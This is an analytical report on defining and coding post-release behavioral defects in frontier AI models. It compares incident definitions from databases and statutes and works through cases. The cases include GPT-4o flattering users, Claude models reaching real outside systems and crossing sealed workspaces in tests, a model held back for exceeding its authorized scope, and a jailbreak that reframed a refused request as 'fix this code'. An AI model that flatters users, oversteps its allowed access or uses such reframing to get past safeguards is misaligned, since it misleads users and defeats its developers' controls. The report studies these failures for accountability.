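# Defining and coding serious post-release behavioral problems in frontier models

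## What counts as a behavioral defect, and how existing definitions differ

Frontier models are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, such as the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Developers test these models before release, but testers can only try the situations they think of, so some faults come to light once large numbers of people use a model for their own purposes. Some faults are capability gaps, where the model fails at a task because it lacks the ability, however the user asks. Others are faults of behavior, where the model could have answered well but instead flatters a user who needed correcting, writes hateful posts or goes beyond its instructions. In this report, a behavioral defect is a lasting fault of behavior.

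Counting behavioral defects, whether to compare developers or to see whether things are improving, requires rules for what qualifies. Several bodies have written rules for related purposes. Maintainers of public databases collect harmful events in which AI played a part, and legislators in the European Union, California and New York have defined the events that companies must report to a government. Neither group wrote its rules to count defects, and the rules classify the same behavior differently.

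### From checkpoint to deployed configuration

A language model consists largely of weights, which are numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The model first learns to predict text from a very large collection. The developer then fine-tunes it on chosen examples and rewards the kinds of answers the developer prefers. These later stages shape much of the model's manner towards users. The developer saves the weights many times during training, and each saved version is called a checkpoint. Two checkpoints from the same training run may behave differently.

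The developer picks a checkpoint for release, but users rarely use it on its own. The company that runs the service starts every conversation with a system prompt, which gives standing instructions on matters such as tone and forbidden topics. It also adds filters that block some requests and some answers, connects tools such as web search, and runs everything on serving software that spreads the work over many machines. The checkpoint together with these additions is the deployed configuration. A fault in any part of it can cause bad behavior, and users usually cannot tell which part is responsible. The developer can also change a part without changing the model's name, so one version (the model as the developer names or dates it for users) may cover several checkpoints over time.

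Lawmakers and database editors apply their definitions to different parts of this arrangement. The California and New York statutes concern a "frontier model", which both define as a broadly trained model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 computing operations. The EU definition concerns an "AI system". The AI Incident Database (AIID), a public archive of harms involving AI, uses the broadest definition. Its *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) counts interfaces, data, human operators and organizational workflows as parts of the system where they matter to the event. This definition suits behavior because users interact with the whole configuration, but under it, a coder who records only "the chatbot" loses the detail needed to tell whether two reports concern the same fault.

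### A standing defect and a dated incident

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) draws on safety practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power to distinguish defects, which it calls issues or flaws, from incidents. Issues or flaws are conditions of a system that become prerequisites for incidents once the system meets an external environment. Incidents are events that caused harm or could have caused it. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) borrows a similar distinction from computer security, comparing an AI risk that has not yet produced harm to a software vulnerability and an incident to an exposure. One of its examples is a defaced stop sign that fools an image-recognition system, a weakness that researchers had demonstrated but nobody had yet exploited.

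The word "incident" means different things in different fields. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident”* explains that in aviation, an accident involves substantial damage or loss of life, while an incident is an event that sharply raises the risk of an accident, such as a small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out. Most of the AI definitions below use "incident" for something closer to what aviation calls an accident.

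The number of defects can differ greatly from the number of incidents. Suppose a released assistant tells nearly every user who pastes in a contract that it is safe to sign. That is one defect from the day of release. If every user also asks a lawyer, the defect causes no harmful incidents. If 81 shop owners sign and each loses $20,000, it causes 81. The assistant behaves the same way in both cases, but the incident count depends on how many people use it, what they do with its answers and whether anyone reports the loss.

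### What the existing definitions admit

The AIID accepts the widest range of events. Its definition of an incident begins with an "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" and adds that an AI system must have played a part. "Alleged" is there on purpose, since the editors record publicly documented allegations and do not rule on each factual claim. In the current guide, dated October 1, 2026, Atherton and McGregor set five questions for every submission:

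- Is there a specific event?
- Can the editor identify an AI system?
- Did that system help to cause the event?
- Was there harm or credible near harm?
- Is the evidence adequate?

On causation, the editor asks whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system.

The AIID's bar for harm is low by legal standards. A corrected court filing or an unjustified account suspension may count as harm, but ordinary annoyance and routine downtime do not. An event counts as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. For example, a robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not.

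The AIID puts defects that are not tied to an event in a separate category, the "issue". By 2022, reports of unrealized risks had accumulated in the review queue, and McGregor and colleagues introduced this category for an alleged harm that "has yet to occur or be detected". They also introduced the "variant", for systems that go wrong many times in similar ways. The current guide defines a variant as a distinct incident that involves the same system as a known incident and has substantially similar causes and harms.

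Neither category corresponds exactly to behavioral defects. A group of variants can show the harm that one defect has caused, but it cannot capture a defect with no recorded harm. Issues do not require harm, but they include far more than defects, from a carefully measured fault in a named model to a general worry about deepfakes and online dating. Even a clear failure may not have a settled category. Atherton and McGregor treat a chatbot's wrong answer that nobody relied on as "usually an issue or product error", and by default they exclude benchmark failures, proof-of-concept attacks and general criticism of a product from the incident collection.

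The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body with 38 member states, divides the field by outcome. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, an AI incident leads directly or indirectly to actual harm, and an AI hazard could plausibly lead to an incident. The same four groups of harm apply to both:

- injury or harm to health;
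- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of law that protects fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The OECD wording covers an "event, circumstance or series of events". A standing defect is arguably a circumstance, so it can count as a hazard if the behavior could plausibly lead to a listed harm. The OECD's monitor, however, depends on news coverage. Software groups articles into events, and language models sort those events into incidents, hazards and unrelated matters. The monitor therefore misses any defect that no outlet covers. The OECD also warns that articles published more than four days after an event are likely to become a separate event, so a defect that stays in the news for weeks may be recorded more than once.

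The EU AI Act sets a higher bar because it requires a specified result that has already happened. Under Article 3(49), an incident or malfunction counts as a "serious incident" if the AI system's failure results, even indirectly, in death or serious harm to health, a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, the infringement of Union-law obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows this definition unchanged. The fundamental-rights category probably covers the widest range of model behavior, because unlawful discrimination need not injure anyone physically. An assistant that merely flatters its users would seldom cause any of the four results.

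The EU term appears in two separate reporting duties. Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, and the amendment text (Council of the EU, 2026) postpones the main requirements for these systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type. Article 55(1)(c) covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models. Providers of these models report to the EU's AI Office. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) covers Article 73 and expressly excludes the duty for general-purpose models.

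A voluntary code of practice spells out part of that second duty. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories agree to monitor media reports, research papers and incident databases, to report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days depending on severity, and to include a root cause analysis. That analysis could well uncover a behavioral defect, but only after the defect has contributed to a serious incident.

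California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a "critical safety incident" in four clauses. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the enacted text, gives them in this order:

1. Somebody gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them without authorization, and death or bodily injury results.
2. Harm results from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. A catastrophic risk is one of contributing to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or to over a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.
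3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" that the developer has in place. The behavior must occur outside a test designed to elicit it, and its manner must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the fourth clause can apply before anyone suffers harm. It also comes closest of anything in these laws to describing a defect, because the "incident" in that clause is the model's behavior. But the clause protects the developer's oversight of its model, so it doesn't cover a model that misleads a user about a contract. It also doesn't depend on release, since a report under SB 53 must state whether the incident was associated with internal use.

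New York has adopted California's definition. An earlier version of its RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) tied safety incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or a billion dollars in damage (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026). The replacement text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's four clauses. The governor signed it on March 27, 2026, according to BillSponsor's legislative tracking page, *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). A developer generally has 15 days from discovery to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York.

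The table below applies the definitions to the invented contract assistant and to an unreleased model that deceives its developer during internal use. The entries are interpretations of the definitions' wording, and no editor or regulator has ruled on either case.

| Situation | AIID | OECD | EU, Article 3(49) | SB 53 and RAISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers show that the released assistant approves almost any contract; no known loss | Issue | Hazard, if harm to property is plausible | No | No |
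| One shop owner relies on it and loses $20,000 | Incident | Incident, if the loss counts as harm to property | Only if this is "serious harm to property" | No |
| Eighty more owners lose money the same way | Variants or new incidents | Incident; one "series of events" or several | Depends on how serious the losses are | No |
| An unreleased model deceives its developer to escape monitoring; no harm | Probably an issue | Hazard, if a listed harm is plausible | No | Yes, if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |

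Under the definitions in the columns, the assistant's defect is at most an issue or a hazard until someone loses money, and it never falls under the American statutes. The additional losses in the third row could count as one incident or eighty. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the field has not settled when a single incident begins and ends, or whether recurrences of the same failure count once or many times.

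A count of defects should not require realized harm. Under that requirement, two assistants with identical faults would score differently if one had a thousand times as many users, and a dangerous fault repaired before anyone suffered would not be counted. Harm can also go unrecorded. Sidhu and colleagues point out that providers may be unable to detect incidents with diffuse effects and must then rely on the people affected to report them. Requiring harm does have advantages. A loss has a date and a victim, outsiders can often check it, and a government that penalizes companies for not reporting needs a trigger they can recognize. Without the requirement, trivial complaints can also inflate the count, so another criterion has to exclude them.

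### A working definition and its five tests

This report's working definition of a behavioral defect is a repeatable tendency of a released model, in ordinary use, to act against its developer's stated standards or the user's evident interest. No statute or database uses this definition. It yields four tests, and a fifth, seriousness, determines which defects are counted. Later sections include cases that make each test hard to apply.

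A model counts as released when people outside the developer can use it for their own purposes. California and New York statutes already have workable wording for this. Both define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, unless the third party's primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. This test excludes the unreleased model in the table, no matter how alarming its behavior. Limited previews remain somewhat unclear because a customer may be both a user and an evaluator.

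Ordinary use excludes jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model produce what its safeguards are meant to block, but it has to include more than the uses a developer recommends. The EU AI Act distinguishes "intended purpose", the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and documentation, from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which departs from that purpose in ways that follow from predictable human behavior. People will ask a general assistant about their contracts and their symptoms even if the terms of service advise against it, so ordinary use has to include those requests. Coders will have trouble with requests that fall between these and deliberate attempts to defeat the safeguards.

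Under the definition, a behavior is wrong if it breaches either of two standards. The first is the rules that many developers publish for how their models should behave. If coders used only this standard, a developer could avoid defects by publishing no rules, while one with demanding rules would have many. The second standard is the user's evident interest, meaning what the user plainly wanted from the exchange, such as a warning about a ruinous clause. The word "evident" should stop coders from substituting their own idea of what is good for the user. This standard also misses some cases. If a user asks for a hateful post and gets one, the model has served that user's evident interest, and only the developer's stated rules can make the result a breach.

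Repeatability separates a defect from a viral anecdote, a widely shared report of one exchange that nobody has authenticated or reproduced. A repeatable behavior may still appear in only some replies to the same request, because language models usually generate text partly at random. If a model misbehaves in 5 percent of replies to a request, a tester who tries 20 times has about a 36 percent chance (0.95^20) of seeing no misbehavior, and needs 59 tries for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. A few failed attempts to reproduce a report are therefore weak evidence against it. Coders need to know the number of attempts and the configuration the tester used, since a later checkpoint may behave differently.

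This definition requires seriousness where others require realized harm, and seriousness is the criterion most open to dispute. AIID editors Atherton and McGregor face a similar difficulty, and warn against a threshold so high that only severe injury qualifies or so low that every software defect becomes an incident. As a starting rule, a defect is serious if it could plausibly have a consequence beyond annoyance for someone who relies on the behavior or is targeted by it. The contract assistant meets this rule even if nobody has yet signed anything, but an assistant that overuses exclamation marks does not. The legal thresholds may still be useful as levels on a severity scale, but using them as inclusion criteria would exclude nearly every behavioral defect.

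### Codebooks, units and agreement between coders

To apply tests like these, coders need a codebook, a set of rules for turning reports into comparable records. It defines each question, lists the permitted answers and explains how to handle doubtful cases. One example is the AI Incident Database's annotation guide for one scheme of classifying harm. Coders using it record whether tangible harm occurred without considering whether an AI was involved, which is a separate question. If the facts are unclear, they enter "maybe". Separating the questions lets readers see which one two coders disagree about.

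The codebook also has to define the unit of analysis, which is what counts as one case. If the contract assistant came in two versions with the same fault, and eighty-one owners lost money, a coder could correctly record one defect, two affected versions or eighty-one events. These totals measure different things, so a total can't be interpreted unless its unit is stated.

Even with a fixed unit, careful people will read some reports differently. The AIID hosts several classification schemes side by side because, as Sidhu and colleagues explain, its founders assumed that reasonable parties may classify the same incident differently. The usual check is to have two coders judge the same reports independently and compare their answers. The plain share of matching answers is misleading, since two people who tossed coins would also match about half the time. Kappa corrects for this. If p_o is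 the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The numerator is the agreement achieved beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0.

Take two coders who judge whether each of 20 reports describes a behavioral defect:

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no |
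|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 8 | 2 |
| Coder A: no | 2 | 8 |

The coders agree on 16 of the 20 reports, so p_o is 0.8. Each coder says yes to half the reports. If their answers were unrelated, both would say yes with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and both would say no with the same probability, so p_e is 0.5. Kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, which means the coders achieved 60 percent of the possible agreement beyond chance.

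Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters most when one answer is rare, as "yes" may well be if coders review a large number of complaints. A high kappa shows that coders apply a rule consistently, but it is not evidence that the rule is good. For ordered scales, such as severity from 1 to 5, weighted kappa penalizes larger disagreements more heavily, so a 1 against a 5 lowers kappa more than a 2 against a 3.

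## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and what "after release" means

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the new version within days because it flattered users so heavily. Researchers call this sycophancy, meaning that the model tells people what pleases them rather than what would help them. The update is a good first case for the five tests because OpenAI confirmed the fault, explained how it probably arose and removed it. Two points are still hard to code. GPT-4o had been available in ChatGPT for almost a year, so it isn't clear that an update to it was a release. Some of OpenAI's testers had also felt uneasy about the new version, so the company arguably knew of the problem before most of its customers encountered it.

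### From rollout to rollback

The dates come from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2. OpenAI began sending the update to users on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday, April 25. Staff watched early usage and feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the effect without changing the weights. On Monday, April 28, they began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o. This took about 24 hours, so the last users probably lost the faulty version on April 29.

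In less than a week, the name GPT-4o covered at least three deployed configurations: the update with its first system prompt, the update with a revised prompt, and the earlier version. A user could therefore have seen flattery on Saturday that someone else, using a different configuration, could not reproduce on Wednesday. Many people were also exposed in that short time. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the week of the rollback, gives ChatGPT's audience as 500 million people a week.

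### How user ratings could tip a model towards flattery

OpenAI trains each update partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and how well the response follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. When the signals conflict, their relative weights determine what the model learns.

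The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was sensible, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But people also tend to favor responses that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen without anyone wanting a flattering model. A user submits a poor business plan, and the model produces one candid reply and one flattering reply. The primary signal scores them 0.8 and 0.5. The signal from user ratings scores them 0.4 and 0.9. If w is the weight on user ratings, then

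total reward = (1 − w) × primary score + w × rating score

The candid reply wins by 0.72 to 0.58 at w = 0.2, but the flattering reply wins by 0.66 to 0.64 at w = 0.4. Above w = 0.375, training favors flattery on prompts of this kind, even though neither signal's score for either reply has changed.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The update also included fresher training data and changes to memory (ChatGPT's use of a person's earlier conversations). Each change had looked beneficial alone, but the company thinks the combination may have led to the flattery. It saw memory make the flattery worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. The system prompt may have contributed too. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, as saying that the update launched with a system prompt that had unintended effects on behavior.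 A coder should therefore record the cause as suspected and attribute the defect to the deployed configuration rather than to the weights alone.

### Why the tests missed it

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared sets of questions. These covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good. None of the evaluations required for deployment tracked sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related subjects such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made that work part of the deployment process. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, whereas sycophancy mainly affects people who mean no harm.

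OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their reactions with those of other users. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of usage. These measures are close to those it had just added to the training. A model that has learned to win approval will do well on a test of approval, so the A/B test was hardly an independent check. OpenAI concedes only that the test lacked the right signals to show the problem in enough detail.

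Some of the staff who talk to each new model at length before launch said that the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed this against favorable results from automated evaluations and A/B tests, launched the update, and later called the decision wrong. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after OpenAI's account, Willison (2025) says the biggest mistake was letting those results overrule the human checks.

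### Four of the five tests

The behavior occurred in ordinary use. According to Georgetown Law, users reported that ChatGPT had praised a deliberately absurd business idea and endorsed a decision to stop taking medication. One wrote that after an hour of conversation the model insisted the user was a divine messenger. Asking for an opinion on a plan is not a jailbreak, even if some users may have been trying to provoke a silly answer, and OpenAI found the behavior in its general traffic.

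The behavior also breached both standards in the working definition. Under the Model Spec, the model was not supposed to be sycophantic, and a user who asks whether a plan is sound evidently wants to hear about its faults. Because the two standards agree, the case is unusually easy to classify. A case where a user asks for encouragement and gets too much of it would be harder to classify by evident interest alone.

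The user reports are weaker evidence of repeatability than they look, because each describes a single conversation and OpenAI has not published how often the updated model flattered people or how much more often it did so than its predecessor. The behavior can be treated as a defect because OpenAI confirmed it. The company had access to usage across the whole service, attributed the change to a particular update, and withdrew that update despite some damage to its reputation. A coder can accept repeatability on that basis but should enter "confirmed by developer, rate unpublished", so that nobody later mistakes the confirmation for a measurement.

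The case clearly meets the starting rule's threshold for seriousness. OpenAI lists validating doubts, fueling anger and urging impulsive actions among the update's effects, and a person who acts on such encouragement can suffer more than annoyance. The case's place on a severity scale and what the later lawsuits over GPT-4o add are separate questions.

### An update under an old name

The remaining criterion is whether the model was released. Users had it, but a coder also needs a release date, which could be either GPT-4o's original launch or the April 2025 update. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and, by its own count, had since issued five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness without changing its name. If the May 2024 launch counts as the release, the defect appeared eleven months later, and no test before the launch could have found it because the faulty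 checkpoint did not yet exist. If the update counts as a separate release, the defect was present from the first day and the tests for that update missed it.

The second reading is better because OpenAI evaluated the update separately, debated whether to deploy it and chose to go ahead. One lesson OpenAI drew was that "There's no such thing as a 'small' launch". Judging how well testing works also requires connecting a defect with the tests that could have caught it.

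If every update counts as a release, a single product can have hundreds of releases, because companies revise prompts and filters constantly. A developer that updates often will then look good on any measure of defects per release. Coders should therefore count defects without dividing by the number of releases. A new configuration resets the release date but adds to the total only if it brings a new defect. Coders should also record the launch date of the version name, so that readers who prefer to date release from that launch can recalculate.

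The participants in the A/B test were customers using ChatGPT for their own purposes, so under the working definition OpenAI had already released the update to a few people before April 24. A yes-or-no field can't record this, so release status needs three values: unreleased, limited (some outsiders can use the model for their own purposes) and general. The update moved from limited to general release on April 24 and 25. OpenAI has not said when the limited phase began.

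### Did OpenAI already know?

The testers' unease matters because a list limited to problems that developers discover after release might leave out those they already knew about. A strict version of that rule could exclude the clearest case in the collection.

Georgetown Law argues that OpenAI released the update despite recognized issues. There is a fair case for this view. People at the company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, the Model Spec identified sycophancy as a fault, and experienced testers on staff had noticed something wrong with the update. Management considered their concerns before the launch, and OpenAI later said the testers had been "hinting at something important".

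The opposing argument is that the testers' remarks did not identify sycophancy. By OpenAI's account, they were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and nobody had listed sycophancy as something to look for in hands-on testing. "Slightly off" could have described almost any fault, including excessive coldness. OpenAI has also not published how often testers say such things about updates that turn out well. If they do so half the time, the remark is weak evidence of anything. But the evidence for this argument comes from OpenAI, which has the most to gain from it, and Georgetown Law lists what OpenAI knew before April 25 among its open questions.

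What separates the two views is how specific a warning has to be before it counts as knowledge. A workable threshold is whether a colleague who read the warning could have designed a test for the behavior. "It praises bad plans" meets this threshold and "it feels off" does not. The codebook should have a field for prior knowledge with three values:

- **Known:** a record from before general release describes the behavior in that model specifically enough to test for it.
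- **Warned:** someone raised a concern before general release, but it did not identify the behavior.
- **None on record:** no public evidence of either.

The GPT-4o update is "warned". If internal documents later show that a tester had complained of flattery, it becomes "known".

This field should not decide whether a defect enters the count. If known defects were exempt, a developer could lower its total by documenting a defect and shipping the model anyway, even though users would meet the same behavior. The field is useful for comparing defects that testing failed to find with defects that somebody found and management accepted.

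### One disclosure about three models

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model gained unauthorized access to outside systems, across three organizations. In these tests, a model had to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left it connected.

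The disclosure covered Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and what Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes as an internal research model not intended for general release. The relevant release status is the one each model had when it acted. A coder who instead used their statuses on the day of the news, when one model was public, one restricted and one unreleased, might wrongly count two of the three cases as post-release problems.

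For Opus 4.7, the release and the earliest incidents are close in date. BotCity's *Anthropic Locks Mythos After Corporate Network Attack Success* (2026), a podcast episode of April 16, describes the model as just released, and eddyariki's *Week in Review* (2026) dates the release to the Thursday of that week, also April 16. Neither is a strong source, but they agree. Anthropic dates the earliest incidents to April without giving a day or naming the model. They probably involved Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, and could have occurred before or after its release. In a follow-up assessment of September 9, however, Anthropic says that all the incidents occurred in evaluations that it regularly runs before release, which makes it more likely that the April incidents came before the release.

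Mythos 5 reached outsiders in June 2026. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic offered it only to vetted organizations, while the general public received Fable 5, which has the same underlying architecture but more restrictive safeguards. Anthropic gives no date for the Mythos 5 run, so "probably unreleased" is again the best available entry. The internal model is simpler to code because its written reasoning during the run mentions June 2026, and no outsider could use it then or later.

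The September assessment added a fourth incident, from January 2026, which involved an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6. The version name is misleading because it is also the name of a released product, and the checkpoint that broke into the systems may not be the one that Anthropic shipped.

| Model | Date of the event | Status at the event | Setting | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Opus 4.6 checkpoint | January 2026 | Probably unreleased | Test | Not counted |
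| Opus 4.7 | Probably April 2026 | Probably unreleased | Test | Not counted; candidate |
| Mythos 5 | No date given | Probably unreleased | Test | Not counted; candidate |
| Internal research model | Probably June 2026 | Unreleased | Test | Not counted |

All four cases can be classified by their setting, even where the date is inconclusive. Anthropic or its partner set the task, told the model to attack something, and ran it without the filters and monitoring that accompany the released products. The Opus 4.7 runs would not be ordinary use even if they turned out to date from late April.

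These cases are still incidents, because real organizations lost control of their data. The AI Incident Database has an entry for the Mythos 5 case, and OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) attributes the unauthorized access to a malfunction of AI systems. The harm happened outside the test, but a count of defects measures how released models tend to behave for their users.

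### When a test is evidence about a released model

"Candidate" in the table marks a record that does not count toward the total until someone shows the behavior in ordinary use. The records for Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 are candidates because people outside Anthropic later used both models, and a tendency seen in a test may well persist in the product.

Anthropic's view of that tendency has changed. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, reasoning that the models had believed they were in a simulation. In September it wrote that it should not have based such strong claims on the models' own statements. It had since shown separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs that the model received during the incident, one at a time, and the copies judged 79 percent of them to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly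 labeled incoming evidence as real in about 1 percent of its actions. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness in pursuit of the task and to biased reasoning, in which the models read evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

It is less certain whether users should expect the same behaviors. Anthropic thinks they are unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing Claude to conduct a cyberattack, and says the safeguards on its released models would add a layer of defense. Its further tests give some reason for doubt. Anthropic placed models in simulated software and data-engineering jobs that they could not finish without crossing the boundary of their sealed workspace. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59 percent of runs and Opus 4.7 in 48 percent, compared with 15 percent for the newer Opus 5 and none for Mythos 5.1. These tests are closer to everyday work than a hacking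 exercise is, because programmers do give assistants tasks that turn out to be impossible.

An automated tester built the situations behind these percentages to draw out bad behavior, and Anthropic says it doesn't know how often such conditions arise in deployment, so the percentages don't estimate what customers experience. The argument from safeguards is persuasive for Opus 4.7, whose public configuration includes them. It is weaker for Mythos 5, which goes to vetted customers with some constraints removed. If one of those customers uses it for authorized security testing, attacking a practice target is ordinary use for that customer.

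A test result should therefore count as evidence of a defect only if the tester used the configuration that users receive, including its filters, and set a task that an ordinary user might set without hoping for misbehavior. The breaches fail both conditions. The engineering scenarios come closer to meeting the second, which is enough to record them as candidates but not to count them in the total.

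Mythos 5 also tests the field for prior knowledge. Anthropic trained two versions, and its evaluations showed a slight decline in alignment in the second, within the range of variation between earlier training runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic chose it. As with GPT-4o, people's preference for a model outweighed weak evidence of a problem. Anthropic says that its pre-release audit gave no indication of anything this severe, but it had described milder forms of both behaviors in earlier publications, so "warned" fits Mythos 5 better than it fits GPT-4o.

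### GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that OpenAI held back

On September 28, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' account of the report, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

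The fault resembles the one in Anthropic's disclosure and is simpler to code. The model is unreleased and the fault appeared in a test, so the case is not counted. If OpenAI repairs the model and releases it, coders make a new judgment about the released configuration. If OpenAI releases the model without fixing the fault and users encounter it, the case is counted as "known", since the testers evidently identified what was wrong.

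A count of released defects does not distinguish a developer with a dangerous model in the laboratory from a developer with no such model, so readers who want to know what the newest systems are inclined to do should not rely on it. But counting defects in unreleased models would penalize the decision to hold a model back. Problems that developers catch before release should be listed separately, with a warning that outsiders see only those that companies announce or journalists uncover.

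### Rules for status, setting and dates

Coders label the deployed configuration's **release status** on the day of the behavior as "unreleased", "limited" or "general". They do not infer it from the version name or from the model's status when the news appeared. If the sources leave the order of events unclear, they enter the more likely value with "probably".

**Setting** is "ordinary use" if the person giving the task was pursuing a purpose of their own, and "test" if the purpose was to evaluate the model. Use by participants in an A/B test counts as ordinary use. Only defects in ordinary use count toward the total, but a test result on a released model may support a candidate record.

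One date per case is not enough, as the two existing databases show. The entry in the AI Incident Database (2026) is dated July 30, 2026, because its editor defaulted to the date of first public disclosure. The OECD's entry is dated September 1, although its summary places the events between April and July. Someone charting incidents by quarter from either source would put the April breaches in the third quarter. The codebook needs at least the following dates.

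| Date | Rule | GPT-4o update | Anthropic's test breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | First day on which users could meet the behavior; in a test, the day of the event | April 24, 2025; earlier for the A/B group | January 2026 for the Opus 4.6 checkpoint; from April 2026 for the others |
| Discovery | Day on which the developer recognized the problem | By April 27, 2025 | July 23–24, 2026; August for the January event |
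| Disclosure | First public confirmation by the developer | Week of April 28, 2025 | July 30, 2026; September 9 for the January event |
| Mitigation | First change that reduced the behavior or exposure to it | Late on April 27, 2025 | July 23, 2026, when Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations |
| Fix | Day on which the last user lost access to the faulty configuration | About April 29, 2025 | Not applicable |

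Where a source gives only a bound, coders should enter the bound. For the GPT-4o update they should enter "by April 27", because OpenAI's staff may have recognized the flattery on Saturday, April 26. Coders should record discovery by outsiders separately when it differs from the company's. Users noticed the GPT-4o problem at about the same time as OpenAI, but the two breached organizations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not detected anything.

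For this case, "fixed" should mean only that OpenAI returned GPT-4o to its previous version. That ended the excess sycophancy the update had introduced, but some may have remained, since OpenAI had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o before the update existed. Three months later, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its corrective measures and had not arranged for independent verification. The level of sycophancy in the restored version should stay blank until someone measures it.

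## The Fable 5 suspension of June 2026: jailbreak or defect

On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a US government order led the company to switch the model off for all its users. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past the model's safeguards. Coders have reason to count the incident, because Fable 5 was on general release and Anthropic thought the problem worth a new filter, but the ordinary-use test excludes jailbreaks. To apply that exclusion, coders need a way to tell a jailbreak from a defect.

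### From release to redeployment

Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 share an underlying model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5's main safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange for dangerous requests or answers. When a classifier detects one, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user receives a notice. At launch, Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

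Amazon has declined to discuss its findings. Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, by the firm's founder, Katie Moussouris, gives the fullest outside description. Anthropic had shown her the report. The researchers took open-source code with known vulnerabilities, added new code with planted ones, and asked Fable 5 to "review the code for security issues". It refused, but when they asked it to "fix this code", it did. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the patches.

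Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case the model wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. The two descriptions are compatible, since a script that checks a patch may have to attempt the attack the patch should stop. Kahn (2026), in *Fix this code*, explains that such output could also help an attacker because the model has to find a vulnerability before it can repair it, so the repair shows where the vulnerability was.

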